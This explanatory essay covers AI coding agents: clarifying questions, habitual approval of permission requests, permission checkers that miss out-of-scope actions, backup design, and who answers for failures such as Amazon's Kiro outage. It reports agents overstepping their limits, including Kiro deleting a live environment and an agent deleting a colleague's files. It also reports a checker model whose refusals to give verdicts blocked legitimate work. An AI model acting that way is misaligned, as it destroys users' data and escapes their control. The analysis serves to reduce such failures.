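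A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original, complete report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask about things users can see or do, such as share an error message or give a version number. Unanswerable ones often concerned the program's internal workings. Similarly, an office manager can say which folders belong to former clients but probably not how the server indexes them.

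They used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions and passes the answers to a separate agent. Its reward gave equal weight to whether a question asked for something the report didn't already contain, avoided stock wording, was answerable, and sought the kinds of information that mattered most. They then compared CLARITI with other sources of questions on 250 incomplete reports.

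| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and did about as well. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three tasks and could easily be due to chance. Complete reports would have removed 25% of this agent's failures, and CLARITI's questions removed 19% without any improvement to the original reports.

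As the number of questions grew, users could answer a smaller share of them and the success rate levelled off, possibly because the unhelpful exchanges clutter the text that the agent has to read. A version of CLARITI built without the reward for answerable questions fits this explanation. It asked 2.5 questions per task, but the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions.

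A language model with the complete report played the user in these tests, and real users may answer less well.

### Approval by habit

Plans and confirmation requests only help if someone reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

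An experiment in the August article gives better evidence. A research firm paid 1,053 people to do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Early in a session they refused about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%. An automatic checker, a second model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have blocked just 89.6%.

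Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers also worked on a practice system, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may be more careful with their own files. The decline over a session suggests fatigue, although people who get through 50 requests may be the ones who click fastest.

People seem to review plans more carefully than permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach. But a plan requires one decision about a whole task instead of dozens about single steps, and an office manager can judge a list of folders more easily than a line of code. Confirmation will probably work better if the software requires it only for a few irreversible actions.

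Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either run the agent without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### A checker has to know what the user allowed

Automatic checkers do less well when an action is wrong only because the user didn't mean to allow it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

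*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher miss rates. The researchers gave three coding agents 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and recorded what each agent's permission checker decided. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the permitted scope. They also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions, and were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than an allowed one.

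The main problem was missing information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the checker let it delete a colleague's. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted area, owner and type of item, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

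| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, with scope sentence | Allowed actions blocked, original request | Allowed actions blocked, with scope sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the cases that needed closer review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, it blocked 134, up from 23.

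When the agents repeated all the jobs with the scope sentence in the request, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden action. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the result shows the effect of perfect scope statements rather than those a trained employee would write. It still suggests that a checker works better for people who can say what they are authorising. Recognising the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment did not require such a statement, which may be why its checker caught 89% of them.

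### Permissions, test copies and backups

Limits on an account's permissions still apply when a model misinterprets an instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the agent, as at PocketOS, could access both the original data and the backups, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

A backup is safe from the agent only if the agent's account can't delete it. The firm can make the copies from a separate account and keep them in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days. With nightly copies, it could still lose up to a day's work. It should also practise restoring the copies before it needs to. Backups can't recall an email or a leaked file, so actions like sending emails and sharing files need confirmation or tighter permissions.

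Separating test and live systems works only if the agent's passwords and keys work on the test copy and not on the live system. A person or an automated process then moves approved changes to the live system. This slows urgent repairs, and the test copy can become out of date, so a change that works in testing may fail on the live system.

Narrow permissions can also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but says they take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. *Aletheia* (2026) tests which permissions an agent can do without. It removes one permission, restores the project to its original state and runs the task again. If the work still passes its tests, the agent didn't need that permission. A failed run is weaker evidence that the agent did need it, because the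 agent may have failed for another reason. The method also tests permissions one at a time, so if either of two permissions would be enough, both may look unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

All these controls take skill to set up. An office manager may not know how to create an account that can move files but not delete them, and a badly chosen limit either blocks useful work or protects nothing. But one administrator can set permissions for a whole office, while a course has to reach everyone who writes instructions.

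### Why safety specialists rank training low

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks workplace safety measures from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, adding engineering controls such as barriers, changing how people work, and providing protective equipment. Training belongs to the fourth level, administrative controls, because it relies on continuing effort from workers and supervisors. For an agent, elimination could mean keeping the backup folder out of its reach, substitution could mean giving it a copy, and an account that can't delete files would resemble an engineering control.

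Medicine has also adopted the hierarchy. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* describes a simplified version with three tiers, with training in the lowest. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026) reports that the NHS in England has taught the hierarchy to its patient safety specialists.

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies published up to July 2015, provides the best support for design changes. It found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when no one at the workplace had to decide to use them. It found safety training ineffective without other measures, though it rated the evidence on training as limited or insufficient. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and all 100 concerned physical injuries, so they support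 design changes for AI agents only by analogy.

Sign-in keys that resist phishing are a closer parallel, and the researchers who ran the UC San Diego Health trial recommended this kind of protection. The key may be a small physical device or a passkey stored on a phone. It holds a different secret for each website, and the browser lets it respond only to the address it was registered with. An employee who believes a fake login page is real still can't use the key to sign the attacker in, because the address doesn't match. But the key won't stop someone from opening a harmful attachment, and an attacker can get around it if the firm still accepts passwords as a fallback.

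Critics object to judging a measure by its place in a ranking. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 measures planned by teams in four British hospitals. They put 35 in the supposedly weak administrative category, which ranged from staff posters to a pharmacist who checks each patient's medicines on the ward. They argue that types of training, such as a lecture and a group simulation, may also have very different effects, and that the fit between a measure and its hazard matters more than its rank. Where people lack knowledge, teaching may work better than an engineering change.

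This objection is partly valid for agents. An agent can't determine from its permission settings which client the office manager meant, so the user has to specify the client. The ranking is more useful for rare, severe accidents, which training alone is poorly suited to prevent.

### Forms that teach as they ask

Training and design can also support each other. *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging* reviewed efforts to cut medical scans that do patients little good. Every study that combined education with other measures reported fewer of these scans, while measures used alone had mixed results. These studies don't show how much the education contributed, but they suggest that education works better alongside other changes.

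For agents, a short form could do both jobs. It might have fields for the exact items to change, what must stay as it is, and what the agent should do if it gets stuck, with a line under each explaining why the answer matters. Some of the educators left stock sentences and empty blanks in their prompts, so a form should avoid ready-made answers and block a risky task while an important field is empty. It shouldn't require as much effort for a task that only reads files, or people will learn to type anything that gets them past it.

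The answers could also set the agent's permissions. If the office manager names four folders, the software could give the agent access to only those four. A mistake in the form would then usually block the agent instead of letting it delete something, although naming the wrong folder would still put that folder at risk. Nobody seems to have compared such a form with a course, so its benefit is a guess based on these separate findings.

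Users can learn from agents' questions in the same way. Someone who gets the same question about client records every week will probably start answering it in advance. An employer can also collect the questions that agents ask most often. Questions that staff can usually answer belong in the form or a short lesson, while answers that are the same every time belong in a context file, so that nobody has to remember them.

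## Who should answer for a failure

When an agent does damage, the company that made it or the employer that uses it may call the failure a user error. That can mean that someone wrote a careless instruction, that someone gave the agent too much access, or that an employee believed bad advice. A course in writing instructions would not correct the last two.

"Answering" for a failure is also ambiguous. One person may deserve criticism for it, a company may pay for the damage, and someone else may be best placed to prevent it from happening again. A dispute about an outage at Amazon shows why it helps to separate these roles.

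### The Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

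The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers did not need that approval here. Employees also described an incident involving a different Amazon tool. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the December outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and maintains that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected one of the company's 39 regions and one service there, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. No customers contacted Amazon about the outage. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and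 that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). The dispute is therefore about which part of the company the event affected, not whether it happened.

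After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's summary also lists staff training among the new safeguards, but Amazon's statement does not mention training.

### How both accounts can be true

The Financial Times reported that the agent chose to delete the environment, and Amazon said the account it used had too much access. The outage required both. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that does not show that an engineer would have done so.

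Amazon does not say why Kiro chose deletion or who the "user" was. The person who made the mistake could be the engineer, an administrator who set up the account, or whoever decided that these changes needed no second approval. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer may not have known how much the agent could do.

Amazon's statement also omits the pressure on staff to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. There is no evidence that this goal affected the engineers in December, but an employer that pushes staff to use an agent is more responsible for the conditions in which they use it.

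The newspaper's account, as others have summarised it, includes no comparison with outages that engineers cause without AI. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates. It is also unclear whether someone approved the deletion, had approved such actions in advance, or had switched off approval requests.

Neither account quotes the instruction the engineers gave Kiro, so nobody outside the company can tell whether better wording would have prevented the outage.

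The Decoder argues that adding safeguards only afterwards "sits uneasily" with the claim of simple user error. This is partly fair, since peer review could have stopped the deletion and its absence was therefore one of the causes. But a company doesn't admit fault by improving its controls. US federal courts generally don't accept later safety measures as proof of negligence, partly because accepting them would discourage repairs.

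A month later, Amazon used the same phrase, "user error", for a different kind of mistake. In a statement about outages on its shopping site, it said that only one had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. A clearer question might not have helped, because the wiki would still have been wrong. The engineer could have checked the advice, and someone else could have updated the page.

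Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting about them. The removal may have corrected an error or protected a product, and the two versions of the document don't show which.

### Why users should bear some responsibility

Users often know better than the agent's maker what is at stake in a task, and they can decide not to give it to an agent.

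Many users also choose what the agent may do. AWS told CRN that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take" (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Someone who turns off approval requests to save time has accepted a risk, at least if the product explained it. This argument is weaker in an office where the IT department sets up the accounts and the user has never seen the settings.

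If somebody else always bears the loss, users have less reason to spend five seconds naming the right folder. Economists call this moral hazard, and it affects companies too. A vendor whose customers absorb every loss has less reason to build an undo button, and an employer that can blame its staff has less reason to restrict an agent's access.

### Why blaming users can be unfair

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a common way of misplacing blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

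One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them.

People who write instructions for agents are in a similar position, because they control their own words but not the model, the developer's system prompt or, often, the agent's permissions. Still, Elish's argument depends on how much control the person had. It is a much stronger defense for an engineer who did not know that an agent could delete a live system than for one who knew and let it run unsupervised.

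Anne Adams and Angela Sasse made a related argument about passwords in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). They collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at two organisations. Employees who had to remember many passwords and change them often tended to pick weak ones or write them down. The rules did not fit the way people worked, but security departments saw this behaviour as carelessness.

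A firm that demands a full page of requirements for every small agent task may get the same result, with staff pasting in old text to satisfy the rule. But Adams and Sasse also found that users knew little about the real threats, partly because security staff told them so little, and recommended better communication as well as better design. Their study supports a course that explains how agents go wrong more than one that hands out rules.

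Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), arguing that people can be right to ignore security advice. Suppose a type of attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow wastes more time than the attacks do, even if it prevents all of them. People who give such advice tend to overlook this time because they aren't the ones spending it.

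The same calculation applies to instructions for agents:

time worth spending per instruction = chance that the extra care prevents a failure × time lost in that failure

If extra care prevents one failure per 50 instructions and each failure takes ten minutes to repair, spending up to 12 seconds on that care is worthwhile for each instruction. If it prevents only one failure per 10,000 instructions but that failure would destroy 200 hours of work, the limit is 72 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a user can reasonably write a request for a summary quickly and should slow down before asking an agent to delete anything.

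Herley's argument is a weaker excuse for users when other people suffer the harm. An employee who skips a check to save a minute may lose nothing when a client's records disappear, even though the client's loss outweighs the minute saved.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party who could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, regardless of who was careless. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

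Suppose 10,000 people use an agent, and it wrongly deletes their files 500 times a year. The costs and effects of the two measures below are invented, except for the course's 6% reduction, which comes from the earlier example.

| Measure | Cost in the first year | Deletions prevented or reversed | Cost per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour course for every user, at $40 an hour | $400,000 | 30 (6%) | About $13,300 |
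| Recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days | $150,000 | 400 (80%) | $375 |

On these figures, the vendor should build the recycle bin. The comparison slightly undervalues the course, which might also prevent other failures, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion.

The answer is different for facts that only the user has, such as which folder they mean, because typing its full name takes seconds.

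Calabresi's test can be hard to apply because the costs are often unknown, and the parties may disagree about them after an accident. Preventing some accidents also takes precautions from both sides, and making one party pay for the whole loss weakens the other's reason to take care. Finally, the test doesn't determine blame. A vendor might be able to prevent a loss most cheaply even though a user caused it through gross carelessness, and it would then seem fair to ask the vendor to change the product and still criticise the user.

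### Four questions to ask about "user error"

An organisation can check a claim of user error by asking four questions in order.

1. **Would a clearer instruction have prevented the failure?** The organisation can restore a copy of the files, add the missing detail and run the agent several times. If it still fails as often, the wording was not the problem.
2. **Would an ordinary competent user have written that instruction?** Everyone can see the missing sentence after the accident. A fairer check is to give the same task to ten colleagues who don't know what went wrong. If only two of them include the missing limit, most competent users would probably have left it out. This is not conclusive, since a whole office can be careless about a step that takes two seconds.
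3. **Could the designer have foreseen the omission?** The more often ordinary users leave something out, the easier it is to predict. Complaints, earlier incidents and published tests are evidence of what a designer could have known. "Designer" here includes the employer's own administrators if they chose the permissions.
4. **Which fix costs least across all users?** This settles who should make the change, even if somebody else deserves the criticism.

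If a clearer instruction would not have prevented the failure, the user's writing is not to blame, although the user may have made another mistake, such as approving a dangerous command. If a clearer instruction would have prevented it and an ordinary user would have written one, the user is partly responsible. The designer may be too, because a designer can predict some careless errors.

| Question | "Tidy up the old backups" | The Kiro outage |
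|---|---|---|
| Would a clearer instruction have prevented it? | Probably, if it had named the files to keep | Unknown, because the instruction is not public |
| Would an ordinary competent user have written it? | Doubtful, if nobody knew that one file was the only copy | Unknown |
| Could the designer have foreseen the omission? | Yes, since people often say "old" without a date | Yes, since excessive permissions are a familiar hazard |
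| Which fix costs least? | An account that can archive files but not delete them | Narrower permissions, and a second approval before destructive changes |

For Kiro, the public evidence supports the claim that someone managed access badly, but not that the engineers wrote a poor instruction, which Amazon does not claim either. An ordinary engineer might never think to write "do not delete the environment" when asking for a repair. Amazon had clearly foreseen that an agent might take unwanted actions, because Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

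How much the remedy slows work depends on how many actions it interrupts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written by a member of a Kiro team, describes the team's own agent for investigating faults in live systems. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and that the team can require approval for the rest. An engineer reads the agent's findings and decides what to do. An agent that repairs systems would make more changes than one that diagnoses faults, so approvals would slow it down more. But requiring a second person's approval only before a deletion should still take less effort than teaching every engineer to predict what an agent might delete.

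Amazon made the agent, employed the engineers and controlled the access, so it has to answer for the outage whether the cause was user error or AI error. The label mainly affects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells. It would matter more if a customer had the same accident, because the customer's staff would have set the permissions and Amazon would have designed the defaults.

### What the law requires in December 2026

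European law requires organisations to address their staff's knowledge of AI, but does not require a course in writing instructions. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to providers, which supply AI systems, and to deployers, which use them in their work. Its original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

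The EU has since weakened this duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU made the change because a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, dates the change to 27 July 2026 and calls the new duty an "obligation of means", which is a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result.

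The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A lesson on stating limits could count towards that, but a firm could comply with a general course on AI risks that never mentions how to write instructions. In *AI Literacy*, guidance from before the amendment, the European Commission warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might not be enough.

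The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation for harm from defective products, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for such harm even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how they can reasonably be expected to use it. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

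If people predictably give an agent vague requests, a court can consider that when it decides whether the agent was safe enough. This limits the argument that the user should have written a better instruction. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. However, a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage.

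The directive would not entitle the office manager's firm to compensation for its lost backups. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. Someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs might have a case. A business would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

California took a narrower step with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not use the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. They may still argue about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies, so the law does not make them automatically liable.

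Under AB 316, if an agent deletes a client's records and the client sues the firm that used it, the firm cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the vendor designed the agent badly. If the client sues the vendor instead, the vendor can argue that the firm gave careless instructions. AB 316 may make "user error" a more valuable argument because it removes one of the other defenses.

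### What vendors ask of users

Vendors' contracts tend to make users responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals outside Europe required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Reviewing output before using it is sensible for a chatbot's answers, but an agent may delete a file before the user has anything to review.

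Vendors ask more of users in their published guides than in their contracts. Anthropic, for example, advises specific wording and enforced settings. Following such advice would prevent some failures. But a guide that explains how to avoid a danger also shows that the vendor knew about it, so publishing a guide can't by itself make the user responsible for the failure. Under the revised EU directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

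### How a training record protects the organisation

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy*, its guidance on Article 4, that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results. It recommends recording the type, content and length of training, and who took part, so that an organisation can prove it complied. The EU requires no certificate, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* notes that organisations can keep internal records instead.

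Suppose the office manager's firm buys a one-hour course and files the attendance list. Two months later, the manager types "tidy up the old backups" and the agent deletes a client's records. The firm can use the list as evidence that it took measures under Article 4. It can also point to the slide about naming the files to keep, and argue that the manager ignored the training. The firm could make both arguments equally well if the course had no effect on what anyone writes.

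The firm has then reduced its own exposure without reducing the danger, and the manager is worse off than before the course. Because the course taught users to name the files to keep, an ordinary competent user at this firm is now presumed to do so. But most of the manager's colleagues may still write instructions as they always did, much as hospital staff who had just taken a security course still clicked on phishing emails, and the attendance list would not show this.

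The protection is incomplete because employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' negligence at work, so a client who lost records can still sue the firm. The slides may hurt the firm's case because they show it knew agents might delete the wrong files. The client's lawyer can then ask why the agent still had permission to delete files.

Firms still have reason to keep records. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends evaluating the measures regularly to see whether they met their objectives, and an attendance list is not enough for that. A more useful record would include the number of agent failures before and after the course, the details staff had left out of their instructions, and any permissions the firm changed as a result.
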